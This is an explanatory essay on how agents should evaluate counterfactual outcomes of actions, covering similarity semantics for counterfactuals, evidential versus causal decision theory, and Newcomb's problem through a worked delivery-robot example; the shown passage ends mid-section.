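# How AI agents should evaluate counterfactual outcomes of their actions

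## What is an agent asking when it considers an action it may not take?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, or a delivery robot. To choose well, it has to estimate what each action would lead to, but it will carry out only one of them. The other estimates are about events that never take place. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals. They have the form "if A were (or had been) the case, C would be (or would have been) the case", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. An example is "if the robot had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived by noon".

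The label "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because the antecedent need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The speaker may well be arguing that Jones did take arsenic. Similarly, an agent choosing between two actions asks what would happen under each, and one of the two antecedents is about to come true.

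Counterfactuals involve a different kind of supposing than ordinary "if" sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, assuming that Oswald acted alone. To judge the first sentence, a listener treats Oswald's innocence as news and reconciles it with everything else she knows, including that Kennedy was shot. To judge the second, she imagines the moment before the shot, changes what Oswald does, and works out what would have happened next. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about which kind of supposing an agent should use.

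A common way to make counterfactuals precise is to use possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* gives examples of how others might differ, such as a battle that was won being lost or a distant star never beginning to shine. A sentence is possibly true if it holds in at least one world and necessarily true if it holds in all of them. A counterfactual falls between the two. "If the robot had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived by noon" is about only some of the worlds in which the robot takes the tunnel, since it can be true even though the tunnel floods in others. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which worlds to include.

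### A robot, a bridge and a tunnel

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a river and takes either a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is fast when the roads are quiet and very slow in rush hour. Travel time through the tunnel varies less. The table gives the travel time for each combination of route and traffic, with the probability of that combination on a given day.

| | Rush hour | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
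| Bridge | 55 minutes (probability 0.3) | 10 minutes (probability 0.3) |
| Tunnel | 40 minutes (probability 0.1) | 20 minutes (probability 0.3) |

Route and traffic are somewhat correlated, since half of the bridge days are rush-hour days, compared with a quarter of the tunnel days. We can't tell why from the four probabilities.

Today the robot took the bridge and needed 55 minutes. How long would the tunnel have taken?

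### Before the act and after it

Before it set off, the robot could have asked a very similar question about how long the tunnel would take. It didn't know the traffic then, but now it does, or can work it out, because the bridge takes 55 minutes only in rush hour. A good answer to the later question has to take into account what actually happened.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) treats the two questions as different in kind. It builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of seeing, doing and imagining. "What does this symptom tell me about the disease?" belongs to seeing. "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" belongs to doing. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" belongs to imagining, because it asks what would have happened without the aspirin, given that the speaker took one and the headache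 went.

However much an agent learns about what happens when it acts, that usually doesn't settle what would have happened had it acted differently. Suppose half the patients in a trial get a drug, half get a placebo, and half of each group recovers. A new patient has an even chance of recovery with or without the drug. But the results don't settle whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered on the placebo. They fit a drug that does nothing, in which case she would have. They fit equally well a drug that cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keeps ill everyone who would otherwise have recovered, in which case she would have stayed ill. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level, such as doing, almost always leave questions at a higher level, such as imagining, unanswered.

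Before acting, an agent asks what each action would lead to so that it can choose one. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) mentions explanation, diagnosis and credit assignment (working out which of many decisions led to a result) as reasons to ask afterwards what a different action would have led to. Some evidence suggests that asking afterwards helps people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who thought about how an event might have gone, and used those thoughts to make plans, did better in similar situations later. People who focused on how much worse it could have been did not improve, and neither did people who skipped the exercise.

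Hindsight is of limited help, though, because the robot knows today's traffic on the bridge but never saw the inside of the tunnel. The alternative sometimes also depends on other people's choices. EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* describes the case where somebody else would have taken an action if you had not.

### Putting a number on an action

Decision theory describes a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. A state is a way the world might be in the respects that matter, and an act together with a state determines an outcome. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

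The probabilities used to weight outcomes can differ from one action to another. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well go out. Her mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whatever she does. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Passing without fun is worth 1 to her and failing without fun −8; passing with fun is worth 5 and failing with fun −2. She should study, because studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while going out has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

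So the agent needs the probability of each state *if* it performs the act, and there are two serious readings of that "if". Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as a conditional probability. To find P(S | A), the probability of S given A, the agent rules out every world where A is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. An act is then as good as the news that one has performed it:

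$$EV_{\text{EDT}}(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, U(A \wedge S_i)$$

Here $U$ is the value of the outcome that act $A$ produces in state $S_i$. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would bring about. In the version that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out in 1978, the weights are probabilities of counterfactuals:

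$$EV_{\text{CDT}}(A) = \sum_i P(A > S_i)\, U(A \wedge S_i)$$

where $A > S_i$ is short for "if A were performed, $S_i$ would be the case". There are other versions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* they agree wherever their background assumptions hold. For the student, EDT and CDT agree as well, because studying is evidence of a pass only through helping to cause one.

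Even in ordinary data, the action with the better recorded outcomes can be the less effective one. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) describe a clinic that gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. None of the oldest patients recover, whichever treatment they get. When the model's free parameter is set to 0.1, the recorded recovery rate is 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, compared with 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1. Treatment 0 looks worse in the records because the clinic gives it only to patients whom neither treatment helps.

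### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers argue most over a less ordinary case, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who gets such choices right 99% of the time guessed what the agent would do. She put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Nothing the agent does now will change what is inside.

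An agent that follows EDT conditions on each act. The probability that the million is there is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both.

$$EV_{\text{EDT}}(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$EV_{\text{EDT}}(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

So it takes one box. An agent that follows CDT notes that its act has no effect on the contents. Write $p$ for its probability that the million is there. That number goes into both sums:

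$$EV_{\text{CDT}}(\text{one box}) = p \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$EV_{\text{CDT}}(\text{both}) = p \times 1{,}001{,}000 + (1-p) \times 1{,}000 = p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever $p$ is. The agent's forecast of its winnings does depend on $p$, and may be badly wrong at first. If it starts from $p = 2/3$, it expects about $667,667 from taking both. Once it notices that it is going to take both, it should lower $p$ to 0.01 and expect $11,000, but it still prefers taking both.

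People who favour one box point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand, and the agent is supposed to want money. People who favour both boxes ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to do well. She would tell you to take both whether the box is empty or full, so they argue that you should take both without waiting for her advice. They don't accept the one-boxers' wealth as evidence that taking one box is the better choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but weren't made richer by their tickets.

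Defenders of CDT usually add that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reply that the predictor responds only to what she expects agents to do, not to how they reason, so an agent who wants the million need only be predictably a one-boxer. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be wise to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, and still hold that once the boxes are in place the rational act is to take both. That position seems consistent to me. The disagreement is over whether an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

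EDT also has an awkward case. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories*, a parasite carried by cats makes people enjoy petting cats. Of the people who pet a certain kitten, 20% have the parasite, against 10% of those who don't, and the kitten is certified free of it. An agent that follows EDT leaves the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence that the agent has the parasite. This looks silly, since the agent either has the parasite already or it doesn't. Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence, which holds that the agent can feel its urge to pet the kitten, and that petting adds no evidence beyond the urge. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that the versions of EDT that escape such medical cases this way also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They therefore lose the million, and winning it was the best argument for EDT. Philosophers have not settled the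 matter after more than fifty years.

### What the imagined world keeps

In Newcomb's problem, people who favor EDT and people who favor CDT agree on the payoffs and the arithmetic but disagree about what an agent should imagine when it considers an action. When an agent that follows EDT considers taking both boxes, it still treats the predictor as accurate, so it imagines that the predictor was probably right and the opaque box is probably empty. An agent that follows CDT holds the contents of the box fixed, whether it is full or empty, even if that means the predictor was wrong.

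Anyone who imagines an alternative to the actual world has to decide which facts to keep, because changing one fact changes others. Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1947 with the example of a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, provided that the imagined world keeps the oxygen in the room and the match dry. It can't keep every other fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. Those are presumably the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, but that is another counterfactual, so the definition is circular.

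Context partly determines which facts we hold fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual. W. V. Quine observed that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, we could say he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we were discussing his ruthlessness or his weapons. This ambiguity is tolerable in conversation, but an agent with a parcel to deliver needs a rule that gives one answer without someone supplying the right context each time.

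Yudkowsky describes causal decision theory as taking the universe at the moment of the act, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, has the agent consider worlds that match the actual one in every fact that its decision does not causally affect. Both candidate rules assume that the agent can already tell what depends on its act. To determine this, some philosophers rank worlds by their similarity to the actual one, while others use a causal model and set the act from outside the model.

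An agent also may not be able to view itself from far enough outside to use any such rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent is part of the world it is trying to improve, so which action it takes is itself a fact about that world. Since the agent takes only one action, it is unclear what makes that action better than the others. The problem is harder for a program that can read its own code and work out what it will do.

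The robot's case is simpler, but it still needs a rule for what to change and what to keep. If we imagine that the robot took the tunnel instead of the bridge, we remove the 55 minutes it spent on the bridge. We might keep today's traffic. We might also keep whatever led the robot to pick the bridge this morning exactly as it was, but then it is hard to see how the robot would end up in the tunnel.

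## Which alternative worlds count as the closest?

Suppose the delivery robot left the depot at 8:00 this morning, took the bridge in rush hour and reached its customer at 8:55. In some possible worlds it took the tunnel and arrived at 8:40. In others it took the tunnel on a quiet day, or the tunnel flooded, or someone stole the parcel at the entrance. For about fifty years, most philosophers have held that "if the robot had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived at 8:40" is true if, among the worlds where it takes the tunnel, it arrives at 8:40 in those most similar to ours. Hájek rejects this view in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* but remarks that such wide agreement is unusual among philosophers.

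The view has two classic versions, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. One difference between the versions looks technical but matters when an agent tries to assign a numerical value to an action.

### One closest world, several, or none

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) adapted a test for belief from Frank Ramsey. You accept "if A, then C" if C is among your beliefs once you have hypothetically added A and adjusted the others just enough to keep everything consistent. To explain when a conditional is true, and not only when someone believes it, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world in which A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

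A selection function, written $f(A, w)$, picks out that world. It takes an antecedent A and a starting world w, and returns a single world:

$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \quad \text{if and only if} \quad C \text{ is true at } f(A, w)$$

Stalnaker put four conditions on the function:

1. A is true in the world it selects.
2. It selects the "absurd world", where every sentence is true, only if A is impossible.
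3. If A is already true at w, it selects w.
4. If B is true in the world selected for A, and A is true in the world selected for B, then these are the same world.

Condition 4 keeps the selections consistent. Suppose that in the closest world where the robot takes the tunnel, it arrives before 8:45, and that in the closest world where it arrives before 8:45, it takes the tunnel. These must then be the same world. Together with condition 3, this puts all the selected worlds in a single order, with the starting world first. The conditions don't determine what the rest of the order is. Stalnaker thought that it depends on context and that logic alone could not settle it.

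Lewis dropped the requirement of a single closest world. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he counts the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" as true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world where A holds without C. If A is impossible, the counterfactual is true whatever C is.

Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Nothing seems to favour either answer, but Stalnaker's function has to select one world, so one of the two counterfactuals has to be true. More generally, for any possible A, either "if A, C" or "if A, not C" is true. Stalnaker saw this as an advantage, because people normally contradict "if A, C" by saying "if A, not C". For Lewis, the French worlds and the Italian worlds are equally close, so both counterfactuals are false.

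Stalnaker later said that the choice among tied worlds is arbitrary, and that a counterfactual is indeterminate if its truth depends on that choice. Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, noted that this leaves little difference between the two accounts. A counterfactual is true on Lewis's account exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's under every way of breaking the ties. The accounts still differ on "both would have been French", which is false on Lewis's and indeterminate on Stalnaker's.

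Lewis also doubted that there is always a closest world. His example was "if I were over 7 feet tall". Suppose that the nearer his height in a world is to his actual height, the closer that world is. Then a world where he is 7 feet 1 inch is further away than one where he is 7 feet ½ inch, which is further away than one where he is 7 feet ⅓ inch, and so on without end. No world would be the closest, so Stalnaker's function would have nothing to select. Lewis's condition still determines whether a counterfactual is true, because it only compares worlds with one another and doesn't require a closest one.

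The limit assumption is the claim that there is always at least one closest A-world. Hájek, sharpening an argument by John Pollock, Kit Fine and others, holds that Lewis needs it. On Lewis's condition, if Lewis were over 7 feet tall, he would be under 7 feet 1 inch, under 7 feet ½ inch, under 7 feet ⅓ inch, and so on for 1/n inch with every positive whole number n. If all of these would be true, it seems they would be true together. But anyone over 7 feet tall exceeds 7 feet by some positive amount, and no positive amount is smaller than every 1/n inch. So if Lewis were over 7 feet tall, a contradiction would be true. Lewis could reply that one may combine finitely many consequents but not infinitely many. That is a strange position, since each consequent would be true of him even though they couldn't all be true together.

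A robot can mostly ignore this problem. Its clock and map have limited resolution, so it distinguishes only finitely many worlds, and among finitely many there is always a closest one. Lewis's rule for the finite case, which fits both his account and Stalnaker's, is that the counterfactual is true if C holds in every closest A-world. The robot also doesn't need to rank every pair of worlds. Lewis thought a complete ranking would be too cumbersome to keep in mind, and that ordinary counterfactuals usually compare only worlds that have much in common.

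### Why counterfactuals don't chain

An agent that plans with counterfactuals needs to know how it can validly combine them. Three familiar inferences are unsafe because changing the antecedent can change which worlds are closest.

Strengthening the antecedent is one inference that fails for counterfactuals. If the robot had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived at 8:40. It doesn't follow that it would have arrived at 8:40 if it had taken the tunnel and the tunnel had flooded. The tunnel was dry this morning, so it is also dry in the closest worlds where the robot takes it. The worlds where it floods are further away, and in the closest of those the robot is late or ruined.

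Transitivity, the inference from "if A, B" and "if B, C" to "if A, C", is easier to get wrong in practice. If the city had closed the bridge, the robot would have taken the tunnel. If the robot had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived at 8:40. But if the city had closed the bridge, the robot would have arrived much later, because all the cars that crossed the bridge this morning would have been in the tunnel too. A planner makes this mistake if it uses its usual estimate for the tunnel when the bridge is closed. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. But he would not have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian.

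Contraposition is the inference from "if A, C" to "if not C, not A". Suppose the customer wanted the parcel by 8:35, and the robot couldn't have left before 7:50. If the robot had taken the tunnel, the parcel would still have been late, arriving at 8:40. By contraposition, if the parcel had been on time, the robot would not have taken the tunnel. That conclusion is false because, with the traffic as it was, the bridge would have been too slow even with a 7:50 start. The robot could have been on time only by both leaving earlier and taking the tunnel.

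According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think these inferences are valid. They hold that a counterfactual is about all the worlds being considered in a conversation, and that mentioning a flood adds flooded worlds. On this view, the inference seems to fail only because the set of worlds changes partway through. The order of the sentences gives this view some support, because someone who has just said that a flooded tunnel would have stopped the robot can't comfortably add that if the robot had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived at 8:40.

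Either way, the agent has to check whether the worlds relevant to the conclusion are all among those relevant to each premise. In *Sufficient Conditions for Counterfactual Transitivity and Antecedent Strengthening*, Haze shows that transitivity is safe when they are, given a plausible assumption about truth conditions. The bridge closure fails this check because the worlds in which the city closes the bridge are not among the closest tunnel worlds.

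### Nixon's button

This leaves open what makes one world more similar to ours than another. In 1973 Lewis proposed judging similarity by our intuitive sense of overall resemblance. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that this gives the wrong answer in a simple case.

In one example, President Nixon has a working button that would launch a nuclear attack, but he never presses it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. In one world where he presses it, the missiles fly and civilisation ends. In another, the signal fails in the wire and life goes on much as it does here. By ordinary standards, the second world is far more like ours, so on Lewis's 1973 proposal the counterfactual is false and pressing the button would have done nothing.

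The robot's case is similar. The tunnel world that most resembles this morning, in the ordinary sense, is one where something delays the robot by fifteen minutes and the parcel still arrives at 8:55. An agent that relied on ordinary resemblance would often conclude that acting differently would have changed very little, so it could hardly learn anything from its choices.

Lewis accepted Fine's verdict about Nixon but kept the theory. He argued that the similarity that matters for counterfactuals need not match our offhand judgements of how similar worlds are. He proposed starting from counterfactuals that people confidently accept and working out which ordering of worlds would make them true. An ordering chosen this way can't be independent evidence for those counterfactuals, but it may still help with harder ones.

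People usually assume that the past would have been the same whatever they did now. Lewis borrows a story about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But someone might argue that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. This is called backtracking, which means letting the past differ to explain how the counterfactual action came about. Lewis thought that some conversations make backtracking appropriate, but that we soon return to holding the past fixed. He wanted an ordering of worlds that matches this usual practice of holding the past fixed.

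### Four priorities

Lewis ranked the respects in which a world may resemble ours, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid large and varied violations of our laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the world matches ours exactly.
3. Avoid small, local violations of our laws as well.
4. Give approximate resemblance little or no weight, even in matters we care about.

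Lewis's account involves violations of law because he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laws are deterministic. Under such laws, the complete state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. If a world obeys our laws throughout and differs from ours at 8:00 today, it must also have differed yesterday and a million years ago. A world can share our past and still contain a different action only if something in it breaks our laws. Lewis calls a minor break of this kind a small miracle. In the Nixon case, it might be a few extra neurons firing in his brain. The miracle breaks the laws of our world, not those of the world where it happens, since nothing can violate the laws of its own world.

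For the robot there are four main kinds of tunnel world to compare.

| Tunnel world | What happens in it | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One small miracle | History matches ours until just before 8:00. A bit flips in the route planner, the robot turns towards the tunnel, and our laws hold from then on. | 8:40 |
| No miracle | Our laws hold throughout, so history differs from ours at every time. | Anyone's guess |
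| Two small miracles | The bit flips, and later the robot's motor stops for fifteen minutes in breach of our laws. | 8:55 |
| A cover-up | The bit flips. By 8:55 a vast miracle has erased every trace of the tunnel trip, and the world matches ours exactly from then on. | 8:55 |

Priority 1 rules out the cover-up world. That world matches ours at all times except for less than an hour, but its miracle has to remove tyre marks, alter camera footage, reset the battery, and bring back light already on its way into space. Each of these changes violates the laws of nature in a different way, so together they make a large and varied miracle.

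Priority 2 rules out the world with no miracle, because it doesn't match ours exactly for any stretch of time. The worlds with one and two small miracles both match ours exactly until just before 8:00. Neither matches it exactly afterwards, because even a robot that arrives at 8:55 has left tyre marks in the tunnel. Under priority 3, the world with one small miracle is therefore the closest. The robot arrives on schedule in the world with two, but that similarity counts only under priority 4, which can't outweigh the extra miracle.

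In the closest world, the rush hour already under way at 8:00 continues and the robot arrives at 8:40. The same steps select the world in which Nixon's button works.

The closest world can't match our past right up to the action. If the robot was already on the bridge ramp at 8:00, it couldn't have been in the tunnel a second later. Lewis therefore allows a short transition in which the recent past differs just enough to make the change smooth. He suspected that there is often no fact about exactly how the transition would have gone. He also left open whether approximate resemblance should count a little or not at all, because his test cases supported different answers.

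### Gretta's egg

The four priorities do not refer to past or future. They rank worlds that match our past as closer than worlds that match our future only because of what Lewis took to be a fact about worlds like ours. A small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from our history, but only an enormous one could make it match our history again, because it would have to remove the many traces that any event soon leaves.

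Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this is not a fact. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we run the laws backwards from the exact state of the world at 8:05, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on the egg, uncook it, and throw it up into its shell. This requires extremely precise coordination among an enormous number of molecules.

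If we shift a few molecules in the pan in that same state and then run the laws backwards again, the shifted molecules knock their neighbours off course, those disturb others, and the waves never form. The egg stays in the pan, cooling and rotting as we go further back. So the slightly altered state has a past that obeys the laws but in which Gretta never cracked the egg.

Viewed forwards in time, that past is bizarre. The egg forms in the pan as rotten slime, grows fresher, and warms up. At 8:05 Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has a video of her doing so. All these traces are false, because Gretta never cracked the egg. In Elga's world the traces exist before the miracle, whereas Lewis had assumed that in such a world they would be missing until the miracle put them there.

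That world and the one Lewis wanted to count as closest each contain one small miracle. The first matches ours exactly from 8:05 onwards, and Lewis's matches ours exactly until shortly before 8:00, so his priorities give no reason to prefer his. Elga adds that many everyday processes, such as milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering, would illustrate this as well as the egg does.

*Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* offers a repair, which is to count violations of special-science laws as well as those of fundamental physics. These special-science laws would include the second law of thermodynamics, roughly that disorder does not decrease in an isolated system. A world where eggs grow fresher breaks that law on a large scale. The repair depends on treating the second law as a law in its own right. Someone who sees it only as a description of how large numbers of molecules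 usually behave has no reason to accept the extra criterion.

Elga's objection is a bigger problem for Lewis's theory than for a delivery robot, which can use a simpler rule that Lewis described before giving his priorities. The rule is to keep the past as it was until shortly before the antecedent, change as little as possible to make the antecedent true, and let the laws run forward. Lewis thought this worked in ordinary cases but wanted something more general. The rule doesn't cover antecedents without a date, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and it excludes influence on the past by definition, which he thought was too quick because people can make sense of time-travel stories. Neither limitation affects the robot, because its actions have dates and it can safely assume that they won't influence the past. With the simpler rule it still gets 8:40, and the egg makes no difference.

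### From closest worlds to expected times

Now go back to before the robot set off. It doesn't know which traffic it will meet, so it doesn't know which world it is in, and it can't simply look up the closest tunnel world. What it can do is take each world it might be in, find the tunnel world closest to *that* one, and move the probability there. This is imaging. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives a general formula, following Howard Sobel and James Joyce:

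$$P^A(C) = \sum_w P(w)\, w^A(C)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of world $w$, and $w^A(C)$ is the share of $P(w)$ that goes to A-worlds where C is true. If each world $w$ has a single closest A-world, that A-world receives all of $P(w)$, and $P^A(C)$ is the probability that "if A, C" is true, which is the weight causal decision theory uses.

In the robot example with four combinations of route and traffic, if the traffic is already set when the robot chooses, the closest tunnel world to each bridge world is the one with the same traffic. Imaging moves each bridge world's probability to that tunnel world. Conditioning instead drops the bridge worlds and rescales the probabilities of the tunnel worlds so that they sum to one.

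| | At the start | Conditioning on the tunnel | Imaging on the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, rush hour | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge, quiet | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel, rush hour | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Tunnel, quiet | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

At 40 minutes in rush hour and 20 otherwise, the tunnel's expected time is

$$\text{conditioning: } 0.25 \times 40 + 0.75 \times 20 = 25 \text{ minutes}$$

$$\text{imaging: } 0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 20 = 28 \text{ minutes}$$

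The two numbers differ because conditioning uses the traffic on days when the robot takes the tunnel, and those days are mostly quiet. Imaging uses the traffic on all days, 40% of which are rush-hour days. Taking the tunnel is evidence that the roads are quiet, but it does not make them quiet if the traffic is already set.

The three-minute difference affects the choice. For the bridge, conditioning gives 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 10 = 32.5 minutes, and imaging gives 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 10 = 28 minutes. So a robot that follows EDT prefers the tunnel by seven and a half minutes, while a robot that follows CDT has no preference.

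The figure of 28 minutes depends on the assumption about traffic. If a thousand robots copied this robot's route, its choice would change the traffic, so the closest tunnel world would no longer have the same traffic as the actual world. If the robot can see the traffic before choosing, the two methods agree. In rush hour, both give 40 minutes for the tunnel and 55 for the bridge.

After the trip, the robot knows that it took the bridge in rush hour. It can still use imaging, which moves all its probability to the tunnel in rush hour and gives a trip of 40 minutes. It can't condition on taking the tunnel, because that now has a probability of zero, which can't be rescaled to one.

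Ties between closest worlds also matter here. Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so anyone who takes it loses either $99 or $100. If the closest heads and tails worlds tie, Lewis's condition implies that "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. An agent that weights outcomes by the probabilities of these counterfactuals then gives both losses zero weight, and absurdly values the bet at $0, the same as refusing it.

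Imaging avoids this by splitting the probability between the tied worlds, so the bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −$99.50. Lewis's own solution was to use counterfactuals about chances, such as "if you took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half". Joyce doubted that there is always such a chance. Suppose you had had one more child than you ever will. The actual facts don't seem to support any particular chance that she would have become a dentist. In such cases, Joyce requires only that the agent's probability stay within certain bounds.

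### Are causes needed at all?

Imaging is defined using closest worlds and probabilities, without the word "cause". In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that agents should rate actions by counterfactuals, and that this is a different and better theory than causal decision theory. In one of his cases, as Gallow presents it, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it if you do nothing. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort.

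Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing reduces that by 1. You should do nothing, because the window would still break and you would end up with 10 instead of 9. But your throw would *cause* the window to break, and doing nothing would not. Someone who rates actions by how likely they are to cause good results therefore has a reason to throw. Hedden grants that no existing version of causal decision theory recommends throwing, but he objects that its defenders then depart from the idea that was supposed to motivate them.

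Gallow replies that causal decision theory was always about causal influence, not token causation. Token causation holds between particular events, as when your throw causes the window to break, and it matters for blame. Causal influence is about whether something depends on how you choose. Because the window breaks whatever you do, you have no influence over whether it breaks, even if your throw causes the breakage. Gallow says the theory's founders either stated it with counterfactuals or, in Brian Skyrms's case, accepted a counterfactual version. He concedes that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote loosely about actions causing good results.

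Gallow seems to be right about the window example, since nobody on either side of the debate would throw. Much of the remaining dispute is about the name. There is also a substantive disagreement about whether chances can be definite when outcomes are not, but Joyce and Sobel had already raised doubts about this within causal decision theory.

Calling the theory counterfactual doesn't settle what an agent should do. Suppose you took both boxes in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. You can say that if you had taken only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have $1 million. You can also say that the box was already empty, so you would have left with nothing. Gallow thinks many people can hear both claims as true. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything your choice doesn't influence. But if an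 agent has to work out what its choice influences before it can decide which worlds are closest, it can't use closeness to find out what its choice influences. Lewis's priorities were meant to avoid this circularity by using only laws and matching facts.

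## Is similarity the right standard?

Hájek objects to similarity accounts in general, not just to Lewis's four priorities. He rejects two claims they all share, that only the closest worlds count and that closeness is some kind of resemblance.

Philosophers often credit similarity with explaining why counterfactuals don't chain. Hájek points out that any ranking of worlds would explain it equally well. You could rank them by size, by smelliness, or by how little they resemble ours, and the same inferences would fail as long as you considered only the top-ranked worlds. So the logic of counterfactuals gives similarity no special support, and the case for it has to rest on whether it gets particular counterfactuals right.

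### Outcomes that the closest worlds leave out

Suppose nobody ever tosses a certain fair coin. "If someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" shouldn't be true, because tails had the same chance. But any similarity ranking that puts a heads world first, for whatever reason, makes it true. More generally, suppose a world had a real chance of coming about if A were true but isn't among the closest A-worlds. The similarity account then implies that if A were true, that world would *not* have come about, and Hájek can't see what would make that so.

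Stalnaker can call a claim about how the untossed coin would have landed indeterminate, but only if heads worlds and tails worlds tie for closest to the actual world. To guarantee this, a defender would need a ranking on which every outcome with a real chance ties for closest, and such a ranking already relies on chances. Other philosophers accept a brute fact about how the coin would have landed. Hájek finds this mysterious, since you can film a real toss but not an imaginary one, and extravagant, since every possible antecedent would need its own brute fact.

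The closest worlds can also include only some of the ways the antecedent could be true. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false to nearly everyone Hájek has asked, because Baghdad isn't in Italy. But if the speakers are much more likely to visit Rome, they are in Rome in all the closest worlds, so the sentence is true on the similarity account. The same problem arises without the word "or". Most people also reject "If we were in a great ancient city on a river beginning with 'Ti', we would be in Italy", where the city could be Rome on the Tiber or Baghdad on the Tigris.

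Schwarz suggests in *Unspecific antecedents* that such sentences can be true but misleading. A speaker who thought the claim held only for Rome would have used the shorter "if we were in Rome", so listeners assume that the longer sentence covers both cities. People likewise take "you may have tea or coffee" to permit either drink. In another of Schwarz's examples, you bet on red and I draw a green ball from an urn. "If I had drawn a red or a yellow ball, you would have won" suggests that yellow would have won too. Schwarz thinks it still suggests this after both players have seen that the urn has no yellow balls. If so, the suggestion can't depend on there having been a chance of drawing yellow.

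Schwarz may well be right about English, but an agent comparing routes isn't in a conversation. If a plan has a 10% chance of ending in Baghdad, the agent should take that into account whether or not the sentence about Italy is literally true.

### The last moment of the year

An agent's alternatives nearly always leave some details open. For example, "if the robot had taken the tunnel this morning" doesn't specify when it would have set off or how fast it would have driven. Lewis's priorities fill in such details, but in a strange way.

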